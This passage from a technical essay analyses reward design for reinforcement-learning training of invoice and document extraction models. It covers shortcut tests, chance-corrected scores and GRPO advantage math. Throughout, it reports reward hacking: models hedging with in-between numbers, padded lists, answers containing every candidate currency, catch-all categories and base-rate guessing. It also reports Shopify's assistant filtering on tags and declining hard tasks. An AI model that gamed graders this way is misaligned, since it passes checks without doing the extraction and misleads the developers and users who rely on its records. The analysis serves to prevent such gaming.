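A low score doesn't prove that the data is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a data set in which the first sentence of each pair was the correct label. Each hypothesis appeared three times with three different labels, so a model that saw only hypotheses could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both sentences could get everything right without reasoning. A supplier's logo could be a less extreme shortcut on the invoices.

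The developer can instead run the finished model without the document. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 this way, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks that ask about images or videos. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average and often described images they had not been given.

The results are hard to interpret because, as Elazar and colleagues object, a model's answers when the document is missing may reflect its reaction to an unusual input rather than its normal behavior. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested the image-reading model LLaVA on 300 yes-or-no questions. The model was 94% accurate with the images, but without them it answered "no" every time and scored 50%. It clearly used the images when it had them. Likewise, an extraction model that returns USD and net 30 for an empty page may still read an actual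 invoice well.

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment, so the invoice test should keep the prompt exactly the same. *Learning to Look* (2026) keeps the input length unchanged by leaving placeholders where the image data would be, and adds a condition in which the model gets the wrong image. A wrong invoice is a more normal input than an empty page, and its own gold record shows what the model should extract from it.

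### Editing one stated value

Elazar and colleagues turned substitution into a general test. They replaced one part of each input with the same part from five other randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and counted how often the model's answer changed. They used the test only where the correct answer should change, an assumption that held in 92–100% of the 50 cases per data set they checked by hand. Across ten data sets, models' reliance on shortcuts depended mainly on the data. GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but its answers became less sensitive to the replaced part. A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model uses more of its input.

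Random replacement is inefficient for skewed fields. Two randomly chosen invoices have different currencies at most 28% of the time, so in most pairs a model that reads the currency and a model that guesses it would both write USD twice. A better test is to take an invoice that states dollars, change the currency to euros and leave the rest alone. If the model's answer changes from USD to EUR, it read the currency. If it stays USD across many such edits, the model is probably guessing. This also solves the shortage of uncommon cases, because if 85 invoices in a sample of 100 are in dollars, all 85 can become test cases.

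Suppose a model reads the currency correctly on half of the invoices and writes USD on the rest. If 85% of the rest are in USD, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85, or 92.5%, but it follows only half of the edits.

The edits have to change every mention of a value. An invoice may give its currency as a symbol beside each price, as a code next to the total and again in the bank details, and changing only one of these makes the document contradict itself. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) replaces every mention of a person, place or other entity in a text, then checks whether the facts a model extracts change accordingly. *MemoReason* (2026) generates factual and fictitious versions of a document from the same template, because rewriting a passage can also move the evidence or change the sentence structure. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, where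 they could not answer from memory.

An edited invoice can also be implausible. A supplier in Ohio with a US bank account rarely bills in euros, so a model that uses background knowledge might treat a currency changed to euros as a printing error. Edits to the payment terms are easier to interpret, since any supplier might offer net 45.

### Correcting scores for chance

Weather forecasters met the same problem in the 1880s. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, between March and May 1884, whether conditions in 18 districts would favour tornadoes. His results were:

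| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley got 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts right, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, without "any study of the meteorological record". But that forecast is useless to anyone who wants a warning, and Finley did predict more than half of the tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that 72% of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

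A chance-corrected score measures performance relative to a reference that takes no skill. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain over the reference, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would make:

skill = (score − reference) / (perfect score − reference)

The result depends heavily on the reference. Finley's skill is −0.86 against a constant forecast of no tornado, because he made 95 errors and the constant forecast made 51. His skill is 0.36 against a forecaster who predicts tornadoes as often as he did but at random times, and who would be right 94.7% of the time.

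In 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, the share of tornadoes forecast minus the false-alarm rate, which here is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. Peirce imagined that an infallible method makes some of the predictions and a random one makes the rest, and his score is the share made by the infallible method. This fits a model that reads only some of the documents well. If the event is "the invoice is not in dollars", a model that reads half of the invoices and writes USD on the others scores 0.5, and a model that always writes USD scores 0.

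In 1992, Gandin and Murphy defined an "equitable" score as one that treats all forecasts without skill alike. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) summarizes their two requirements. Every random or constant forecast must have the same expected score, and the score must be a weighted sum of the four cells in the table, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate. Gandin and Murphy showed that only Peirce's score, or a linear function of it, meets both. Hogan and colleagues consider only the first requirement essential. Under a score that fails it, a random forecaster can rank above one with some skill, and a forecaster can gain by ignoring the evidence.

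Average field accuracy is not an equitable score, because it gives different scores to strategies that involve no reading. On the currency field, always writing USD scores 0.85 and always writing EUR scores far less. A model that reads the field with 80% accuracy ranks below one that always writes USD. Equitable scores reduce this problem but don't eliminate every incentive to guess, because the equal-score requirement covers only forecasters with no skill at all.

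For the invoice record, the natural reference is the constant record's reward of 0.60. A model with an average reward of 0.80 has a skill of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5, so it has closed half the gap between the constant record and a perfect one. Asadi and colleagues instead report the share of the score available without the input, which for this model is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

Correcting for the base rate can change which result looks better. In the data that Poliak and colleagues collected, the best system at the time scored 92.2% on the ADD-1 dataset and 89.3% on SNLI. Always giving the most common label scored 85.3% on ADD-1 and 34.3% on SNLI. The best ADD-1 system achieved about 47% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the best SNLI system about 84%.

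However, rescaling the record's reward this way does not change GRPO training, because subtracting 0.60 from every reward and dividing by 0.40 leaves every advantage the same. The corrected score is useful for judging the model, but changing what the model learns requires a different reward.

You also can't tell from a skill of 0.5 which fields the model reads. A model that reads every total correctly and fills the other four fields with their common values scores (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 1) / 5 = 0.80. Its skill is 1 on the total and 0 on everything else. M. H. Doolittle, who also reviewed Finley's figures in the 1880s, objected to averaging percentages over different kinds of prediction, and thought correcting such an average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent". Calculating skill separately for each field avoids this averaging.

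## Hedged answers on hard fields

A model that can't read a field may guess the field's most common value, but some graders give more credit for a hedge. A hedge is an answer made vague, broad or multiple so that it earns some credit whichever of several values is true. If an invoice's currency is illegible, a model that guesses the base rate writes "USD" and earns credit only if the invoice is in dollars. A model that hedges might write "USD, EUR or GBP", and its credit depends on the grader's rules.

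### Numbers between the candidates

Suppose the table on an invoice is so garbled that the model can only narrow the quantity delivered down to four numbers: 10 (probability 0.30), 30 (0.25), 70 (0.20) and 78 (0.25). The developer could score the answer in several ways:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the gold value and 0 otherwise.
- A tolerance band gives 1 if the answer is within 5 of the gold value and 0 otherwise.
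- Absolute-error credit is 1 − error/100.
- Squared-error credit is 1 − (error/100)².

The table gives the average credit for four possible answers.

| Answer | Exact match | Within 5 | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (likeliest value) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 30 (median) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 44 (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 74 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

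The average squared error is lowest at the mean, 44, because it equals the variance of the possible values plus the squared distance from the answer to the mean. The average absolute error is lowest at the median, 30. Raising the answer from there moves it closer to the gold value 45% of the time and further away 55% of the time. With a tolerance band of 5, the best answer is 74, because it earns credit if the gold value is 70 or 78, which together have a probability of 0.45. Neither 44 nor 74 can appear on the invoice, so a model that gives either number is certain to be wrong.

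*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes the first two of these results as well known, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that the best answer under a tolerance band is the midpoint of the most probable interval of the band's width. Huber loss, which Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses to compare temperature and wind forecasts, squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. It would not remove the hedge here. If it switched from squared to proportional at an error of 10, the best answer would be 36.

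Graders that give credit for closeness suit forecasts better than extraction. A temperature forecast that is off by one degree is still useful, but an extracted quantity of 44 is no use to a company that received either 30 or 70 units. Godoy's reward for Extract-0 gave credit for near misses on numbers and dates, which left room for such hedges. A developer can look for them by checking whether the model's numbers appear anywhere in the document, although the correct value may not appear there if the field requires a calculation.

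### A strict numeric reward for clinical trials

*Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to extract results from the full text of trial papers, using a reward that left almost no room for numeric hedges. For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, the model must give the number of events and the number of patients in each of two groups. For a measured outcome, it must give the mean, standard deviation and size of each group.

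Whole numbers must match exactly, and decimals must be within 0.001. If n is the number of values, the correctness score is

(1 + number of correct values) / (1 + n)

Choosing the right type of outcome earns the extra point. A wrong type, or an output that the grader can't parse, scores 0. Correctness makes up 0.8 of the reward, and following the required format makes up 0.2.

One trial in the paper reports remission in 8 of 23 patients who received stem cells and 2 of 22 who did not. A well-formatted answer with the right type and four wrong numbers would score 0.8 × 1/5 + 0.2 = 0.36. If the model found both group sizes but neither event count, it would score 0.68. An approximate number scores no higher than a wildly wrong one, but the model can still get a large share of the reward from the easy parts.

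On a benchmark of 413 results from 120 trials, training with per-field credit raised the share of results where the model got every number right from 20.3% to 41.2%, and the share where it got at least one right from 73.8% to 89.7%. Pronesti and colleagues also trained a version with an all-or-nothing reward. On a second benchmark, which tests whether the extracted numbers lead to the right conclusion about a treatment, the original model was 69.7% accurate, the all-or-nothing version 79.7%, and the per-field version 81.6%. The two trained versions differ by about 14 of 725 cases, so part of that gap may be chance.

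The researchers also checked the reasoning behind 132 numbers by hand. Only three of the GRPO-trained model's numbers were right despite faulty reasoning, compared with 13 from a model with supervised fine-tuning. That suggests training with this reward did not produce much lucky guessing, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached a number. However, the output format cannot mark a number as missing, which Pronesti and colleagues list as a limitation. If a paper omits a standard deviation, an invented one scores no lower than a blank.

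### Lists with extra candidates

In a field that accepts a list, a model can hedge by adding candidates. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined how strongly a reward should discourage this in *A²Search*. They used GRPO to train models to search Wikipedia and answer questions, some of which have several valid answers. A properly formatted list earns 0.1 if none of its answers is right. Otherwise it earns 1 − α(1 − F1), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for extra or missing answers. With α at 0.2, any list that contains a right answer earns at least 0.8, however long it is.

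Suppose an invoice shows three reference numbers, one of which is the order number, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The table gives the average reward for listing only the most likely number, the two most likely, or all three.

| Reward | One number | Two numbers | Three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A²Search reward, α = 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
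| A²Search reward, α = 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A²Search reward, α = 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A single number has the highest expected F1 here because the model gives it a fairly high probability. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, one number would have an average F1 of 0.40, and two or three would have 0.50. The longer lists would also score higher at α = 0.8.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with α at 0.2 quickly learned to list many answers, while one trained at 0.8 settled on about one. They chose 0.4, and their 7-billion-parameter model gave 1.51 answers per question on average. Some of the extra answers were legitimate, since an automated check found valid alternatives for 19% of the training questions. But on MuSiQue, a test set of multi-step questions, the model gave more than one answer 47% of the time, while the researchers roughly estimated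 that 20% of the questions had valid alternatives. Hedging probably explains part of the difference.

Research agents, which search the web over many steps, also add wrong candidates. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems 900 difficult questions and counted responses that contained every right answer plus at least one wrong one, such as naming both Brazil and Italy as the winner of the 1994 World Cup. The rate was 10.3% for Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent and 11.7% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, but only 1.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Haiku's rate was low largely because it rarely found all the right answers. Among responses that did find them all, about 13% of Haiku's, 13% of Gemini's and 21% of o3's also included a wrong one. The count includes both hedging and honest mistakes, such as listing Pluto among the planets.

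*TaxoBench* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in a test where agents search for the papers experts cite on a topic. Three newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, and their precision fell.

### Text that contains the answer

Besides the exact string check in the name-and-email grader, OpenAI documents a "like" check, which returns 1 if the output contains the gold value. This gives credit to a right answer with extra words, such as "EUR (euro)". But the output "USD EUR GBP CHF" also passes for every invoice in any of those currencies.

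If the company's invoices use only these four currencies, that answer scores 1.00 on the field, while always writing USD scores 0.85. A developer who compared the model with the constant record would therefore see a model that appeared to read the field perfectly. The model could even copy the whole invoice into each text field and earn full credit for every value the invoice prints in the same form as the gold value.

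Researchers have seen milder versions of this when training models to answer questions with a search engine. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared rewards based on exact match, F1, and whether the response contained the reference answer. The last reward often led to long responses that included irrelevant information along with the right answer. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that its model wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, and attributes this to an exact-match reward. A strict exact match would give such answers no credit, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. *ZeroSearch* used a word-level F1 reward instead.

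The evidence on F1 as a reward is mixed. *R1-Searcher* found that it worked better than the other two rewards. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), training on F1 produced answers about 18% longer than training on exact match, and the model trained on exact match scored higher even on F1.

Answers can get longer without becoming hedges. In *SanSi* (2026), a question-answering model's average answer grew during training from 2.6 words to 3.6 with one reward and 5.5 with another, but a separate grader marked at most 0.7% of answers as hedged. The extra words were often harmless, such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the gold answer was only the title. With the reward that led to the longest answers, the exact-match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share of answers the grader accepted as correct barely changed.

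### Catch-all categories

If a field has a fixed set of categories and the grader requires an exact match, "other" earns credit only when the gold value is "other". A grader that gives partial credit can make a vague category worth choosing. OpenAI's sample instructions for a language-model grader set the score at 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 for anything else. Suppose the gold category for an expense is "printer supplies", and the grader gives half credit for "business expense". The vague answer would earn 0.5 on any invoice. If wrong categories earned nothing, it would have a higher expected score than any specific category the model was less than 50% sure of.

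Shopify had a related problem when training Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants manage online stores. In *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, a post from August 2025, the company says its GRPO reward combined programmatic checks of syntax and schema with scores from language-model judges. When the task was to select customers whose status was "enabled", the model learned to search the customers' tags for that word instead of filtering on the account-status field. Shopify calls this "tag hacking" and says the model used tags as a catch-all in place of the proper fields. This probably happened because tags can hold any word, so a tag filter can pass the syntax and schema checks even if the model can't identify the right field or value.

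Shopify changed its program checks and judges to recognize this and other shortcuts, such as declining difficult tasks. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The quality of whole conversations then matched that of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a schema that allows one value per field, such as a single number or one code from a fixed list of currencies. The model then cannot write "USD EUR GBP CHF". But a single number can still be a hedge, as 44 is in the quantity example, and free-text fields still allow long answers. The gold values must also fit the schema. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* describes Afghan press-release data in which some of the gold entries for the province name several places,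 or a region such as "southern afghanistan". A developer would have to correct or split these entries before using the schema.

A second remedy is exact match after normalization, which converts both values to a standard form before comparing them. The press-release grader ignores capitalization and leading and trailing spaces, and looks up known variants in a table. In that data, 197 of 4,822 items spell the province Paktia as "paktya". Without the table, a model would lose credit on those items for using the usual spelling. The post takes its list of valid provinces from an outside source because a list drawn from the gold values would include their mistakes.

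Even a good table misses some correct answers. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, replaced exact match with GPT-4o as the judge during training. Average accuracy was 3.8 points higher, at 59.5%, and the paper credits the judge with avoiding false negatives. However, the judge used the same instructions in the final evaluation, so this version was tested on the same measure it was trained on.

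Exact match also doesn't teach a model to read a value it can't make out. For the garbled quantity, the best answer becomes 10, the most likely number, and for an illegible currency it becomes USD. Exact match therefore replaces a hedge with a guess at one value, often the most common one. This is still an improvement, because a developer can measure such guesses against the constant record.

For list fields, the developer can penalize extra items, for instance with F1. If the penalty is too small, the model lists everything plausible, and if it is too large, the model drops items that belong on the list. Zhang and colleagues' model gave about one answer per question at α = 0.8, although nearly a fifth of its training questions had several answers. On invoices that cover several orders, a similar penalty could teach a model to report only the first order number.

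### When a range is the answer

One objection to these strict rules is that documents sometimes state a range. Laboratory reports give a reference range for each test, and an invoice may list a delivery time of 10 to 14 days. If the schema allows only one number, the model has to pick one, and the record is wrong even if the model read the invoice correctly.

The schema can instead have separate fields for the earliest and latest delivery day, each graded by exact match. If the invoice states a single day, both fields hold that day. The model then gains nothing by widening the range, because both ends would be wrong.

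A range can also express the model's doubt about a single value, but that needs another field and a different grader. If the grader only checked whether the range contained the gold value, a range from zero to a million would nearly always pass. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), there are scoring rules that favour the honest answer for a range with equal probability above and below it, such as one from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and for the most probable range of a fixed width. There is no suitable rule for the shortest range that holds a given probability, so a developer can't reliably reward a model for giving the narrowest range it is 90% sure of.

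In the quantity example, no range ten units wide is more likely to contain the true quantity than 69 to 79. The midpoint, 74, is certain to be wrong, but the range could help a clerk check the invoice if it were recorded in a field for doubtful readings.

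## Why training settles on common values and easy fields

The scoring rule determines which answer gets the highest average reward, but GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Whether a model learns to read the currency, guess it or hedge therefore also depends on how often it tries each one and how clearly the reward for a whole record reflects a single field.

### One advantage for five fields

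Because the reward averages the fields, a record's advantage splits into one part per field. Let s_k be the record's score on field k, m_k the group's average score on that field, K the number of fields and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

A = [(s₁ − m₁) + (s₂ − m₂) + … + (s_K − m_K)] / (K × σ)

GRPO applies the sum of all five parts of the reward to every output token, including those that spell the currency.

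If every sample in the group gives the same value for a field, that field contributes zero, as when all eight samples give USD for a euro invoice.

Two records can also earn the same reward for different reasons. If one has the right currency but the wrong order number, and the other the reverse, both score 0.8. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO adding up the rewards before standardizing them, which gives different combinations with equal totals the same advantage.

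A wrong value can also become more likely because other values in the same output are right. In the earlier group of four outputs for the sample invoice, the second output's advantage of +0.3 pushed up the probability of its wrong null for the order number. But two other outputs contained the same null and had advantages of −0.9 each. In total, the group pushed null down by 1.5 and pushed PO-48213, which appeared only in the best output, up by 1.5. If the best output had also contained null, the four advantages would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1. The pushes on null would then have roughly cancelled out, leaving the error uncorrected.

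The other fields therefore act mainly as noise. Suppose a model gets each field right half the time, independently, and the average reward in a group is 0.5. With five fields, a record with the right currency scores below that average if at most one of the other four fields is right, which happens 31% of the time. With 21 fields, it happens 41% of the time. The currency still gets the right signal on average, but training needs more samples to pick it out.

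### How a rare value disappears

If a model writes EUR with probability 0.02 and USD otherwise, regardless of the invoice, the chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one EUR is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. This example also assumes that the 15% of invoices not in dollars are all in euros, and that only the currency varies within a group.

Suppose 15% of invoices are in euros and, whatever the invoice's currency, 15% of groups of eight samples contain EUR. About 2% of all groups (0.15 × 0.15) then come from a euro invoice and contain EUR, so training makes EUR more likely. About 13% (0.85 × 0.15) come from a dollar invoice and contain EUR, so training makes it less likely. The remaining 85% contain only USD and give no signal. A lone EUR among eight samples has an advantage of +2.65 on a euro invoice and −2.65 on a dollar invoice. The two advantages are equal in size, but the negative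 one occurs 5.7 times as often.

EUR appears in 28% of groups of 16 and 73% of groups of 64, but group size doesn't change the ratio, which depends only on the mix of invoices.

The outcome is different if the model writes EUR because it read the invoice. The table compares the first model with one that reads the currency correctly in 2% of its samples and writes USD in the rest.

| | Writes EUR at random in 2% of samples | Reads the currency in 2% of samples |
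|---|---|---|
| Groups that reinforce EUR | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Groups that make EUR less likely | 12.7% | 0% |
| Groups with no signal for the currency | 85.1% | 97.8% |

The model that sometimes reads the currency writes EUR only on euro invoices, so training favours reading in every group where the currency varies. Learning is slow at first because 98% of groups contribute nothing, but training doesn't favour guessing in any group. If the model sometimes misreads a dollar invoice, training favours guessing in those groups, and it favours reading overall only if reading is more accurate than the 85% base rate.

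Small data sets make the random case worse. With 100 invoices, the top of Microsoft's suggested range, one pass through the data gives about two groups that reinforce EUR and 13 that make it less likely. If the probability of EUR then falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the next pass contains an average of 0.6 groups that reinforce it. With 20 invoices, three of them in euros, 62% of passes would contain no group that reinforces EUR, even at the original probability.

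### Lucky guesses

GRPO gives the most weight to answers that are rare in their group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, show that when the reward is simply right or wrong, the advantage of a correct answer is

A⁺ = √(number wrong / number correct)

If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but if eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1. The larger advantage is useful when the rare correct answer comes from good reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same weight. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious".

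If p_r is the chance that a model reasons its way to the correct answer, and p_g is the chance that it otherwise gets the answer some other way, its total chance of being correct is p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g. On a question with four options, a model that reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random is right 32.5% of the time, so reasoning accounts for less than a third of its correct answers.

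For a field like the currency, p_g is the base rate, which can be much higher than 25%. If a model reads half of the invoices and writes USD on the rest, 46% of its correct currencies are guesses. Open-ended answers are much harder to guess. On about 7,400 training problems from the MATH benchmark, the most successful constant answer, "2", is right 2.69% of the time. (The paper also says that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers reaches 20.6%. This must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, since no mixture of constant answers can beat the best one.)

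On a dollar invoice, reading and guessing both produce USD, so they earn the same reward. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that a correct form that recurs in a group receives more total credit simply because it appears more often. Suppose that five of eight samples guess USD, one reads it from the invoice, and two get the currency wrong. Guessing then receives five sixths of the positive credit.

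### Frequent small wins

Dividing by the standard deviation has another effect on records with partial credit. Suppose 60% of invoices come from domestic suppliers and have the common value in four of their five fields (currency, payment terms, tax and order number), while the other 40% differ in all four. Sometimes the model fills in the common values and reads only the total, which scores 1.0 on domestic invoices and 0.2 on the others, an average of 0.68. At other times it reads every field but makes one mistake per record, which always scores 0.8.

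Suppose half the samples in each group fill in common values and the other half read the invoice. The better habit gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them, so a small lead on a domestic invoice counts as much as a large deficit on a foreign one. Filling in common values scores higher in 60% of groups and lower in 40%, so training favours it even though reading gets more credit overall. Training also favours it for any other mix of the two habits within the groups.

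Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.1 on domestic invoices and ±0.3 on foreign ones, and training would favour reading the invoice. Dr. GRPO, a published variant of GRPO, leaves the division out. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, it averaged 34.23%, against 34.24% for GRPO. Answers there were scored only as right or wrong, so one could never beat another by a narrow margin. The comparison therefore doesn't show how leaving out the division would affect records with several fields.

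### Easy parts first

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON and tracked the parts of its reward over 250 steps. The reward for valid JSON rose quickly in the first 100 steps. The reward for content, which measured word overlap with a reference recipe, rose more gradually after that. They call this an "emergent curriculum".

The researchers had also built much of that order into the reward, giving valid JSON and the presence of the required fields a weight of 1 each, and content a weight of 0.5. Their explanation, that the push towards valid syntax dominates at first, remains a hypothesis because they did not measure the sizes of the updates. The task also involved no document to read. Still, the final results fit the pattern, with valid outputs rising from 72.1% under supervised fine-tuning to 92.1%, and the content score from 80.0%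 to 84.5%. Most of the trained model's failures that the researchers checked by hand were valid JSON with wrong values or had minor formatting errors. Godoy's Extract-0 showed something similar on real extraction, where most of the gain from GRPO probably came from valid JSON.

The formula for the advantage suggests why a model might learn a hard field only after the easy ones. Suppose one sample in eight has the right currency and the other four fields are each right half the time. The currency then contributes about 0.83 to that sample's advantage, compared with 2.65 once the other four fields have settled. Learning the easy fields therefore makes the signal for the hard one clearer. But while the easy fields are still settling, dollar invoices keep lowering the probability of EUR, and by the time the signal is clear the model may have almost stopped writing EUR.

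Some rewards also give credit for properties that a wrong guess can still get right. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) combines the share of matching field values with a score for how close the record's length is to that of the gold record. A record whose only error is USD instead of EUR is as long as the gold record, so it still gets full credit for length.

### Evidence from skewed labels

The clearest measured case of a model moving towards the common answer comes from classification. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to read a long document and choose one label, with a reward of 1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The model judged whether a contract supports a statement, predicted from a paper's reviews whether a conference accepted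 it, and predicted from a discharge summary whether a hospital readmitted the patient. The hospital data came from MIMIC, a database of patient records.

At the start of reinforcement learning, only 19% to 29% of groups of eight samples contained both right and wrong answers, depending on the task. In most of the other groups, all eight were right. Zhou and colleagues' version of GRPO balances the classes in each batch and discards groups without variation.

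On MIMIC, where 22% of the patients returned to hospital, this method reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.652. Without the class balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients and its macro-F1 was 0.586, down from 0.620 before reinforcement learning. A model that never predicted readmission would score 0.44, so the model had not collapsed completely to the more common label.

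Skew alone doesn't explain the result. In the contract data the rarest label covers only 11% of examples, yet leaving out the balancing changed macro-F1 from 0.851 to 0.857, and on the conference papers it changed from 0.825 to 0.823. The hospital task differs in how much of the answer can be determined from the document, since readmission depends partly on events after the patient leaves. With a reward of 1 or −1, predicting readmission raises the expected reward only if its chance is above 50%, and few discharge summaries may justify that. Predicting readmission for 6% of patients could therefore be close to the best policy for this reward.

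No published experiment appears to measure base-rate guessing directly in a model trained by reinforcement learning to fill several fields. Such an experiment could compare how often the model writes each field's most common value before and after training, and check whether its answers change to match edits to the document.

The nearest evidence comes from *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on products from the AliExpress marketplace. The model is given a picture and a description and writes a record of the packaged weight, the three dimensions and whether a warehouse can safely fold or roll the item. Weight and dimensions each make up 40% of the reward, and foldability the other 20%. In the data, 70% of products are not foldable.

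GRPO with one reward per record raised the F1 score for foldability from 65.5 to 89.6. A constant answer could not score above 82 under any method of calculating F1 for this field, so the model did not settle on the majority answer. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often it gave that answer, and the model often has to estimate a product's weight and size rather than copy them from the description. They also note that foldability, a yes-or-no field, produced more groups without variation than the other fields.

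The results suggest that the risk in extraction depends on how well the model can find the value. A printed currency code is more like the contract labels, which the text determines and the model mostly got right. Whether an unmarked invoice is tax exempt is more like readmission, because the model must infer it from little evidence. In classification experiments the reward depends on a single label, so there is no noise from other fields. That noise could slow both the drift towards common values and the learning of rare ones, so these experiments don't show how fast either would happen in a long record.

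### Remedies that act on the signal

Discarding groups without variation avoids updates from which the model would learn nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised macro-F1 by about 0.01 on each of their three tasks, and that training peaked three to five times faster. For records, a developer would have to apply the filter to each field. If each field varied independently in 20% of groups, at least one field would vary in 67% of groups for a five-field record and in 99% for a twenty-field record. Nearly every group of twenty-field records would therefore pass a filter on the total reward, even though the currency varied in only 20% of groups.

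The filter also does not change the balance between values. In the EUR example, it would keep the 15% of groups that contain EUR, and 85% of those would still come from dollar invoices. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by also balancing the classes, a form of reweighting.

Wang and colleagues' remedy for lucky guesses, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −(number correct / number wrong), so that the advantages sum to zero. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions. Average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO, another variant of GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, and accuracy on SAT questions rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. Judging by the scores, the SAT test had only 64 questions, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers. On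 MATH-500, whose answers are open-ended, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

SignBalance could worsen the problem for a skewed field. In a group of eight, a lone correct EUR would get +1, but a lone wrong EUR on a dollar invoice would get −7. Under GRPO, the two values would be equal in size. Wang and colleagues did not test extraction, but the calculation suggests that a model that writes EUR at random would lose the rare value faster under SignBalance than under GRPO.

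Another approach, used by a 2026 method called GDPO, standardizes each field's score within the group before adding the scores together. The table shows a group of eight records for the sample invoice that differ only in currency and order number.

| Record | Samples | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR (right), null (wrong) | 1 | 0.8 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
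| USD (wrong), PO-48213 (right) | 4 | 0.8 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| USD (wrong), null (wrong) | 3 | 0.6 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Under GRPO, the first two kinds of record get equal credit. Standardizing each field's reward separately gives the record with EUR more credit, because fewer records in the group have the right currency than the right order number. But this method magnifies the penalty for a rare wrong value just as much, so on its own it doesn't correct the imbalance between dollar and euro invoices.

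Separate standardization has had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' product experiment, it cut the error on weight from 30.9% to 26.2% and on dimensions from 22.5% to 20.5%, but it lowered F1 on foldability from 89.6 to 88.3. In their experiment on estimating nutrients from food photographs, it raised the average error from 35.0% to 38.7%.

Both methods still give every token in a record the same advantage. A more precise method would give each field's tokens only that field's advantage, so in the table's first record, training would make EUR more likely and the wrong null less likely. Li and colleagues gave each value's tokens their own advantage and found almost no benefit, with an error on weight of 30.8%, against 30.9% for GRPO. Their model writes out its reasoning before the record, so it has probably chosen most values by the time it writes them. A model that writes the record without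 reasoning first might benefit more, but they did not test one.

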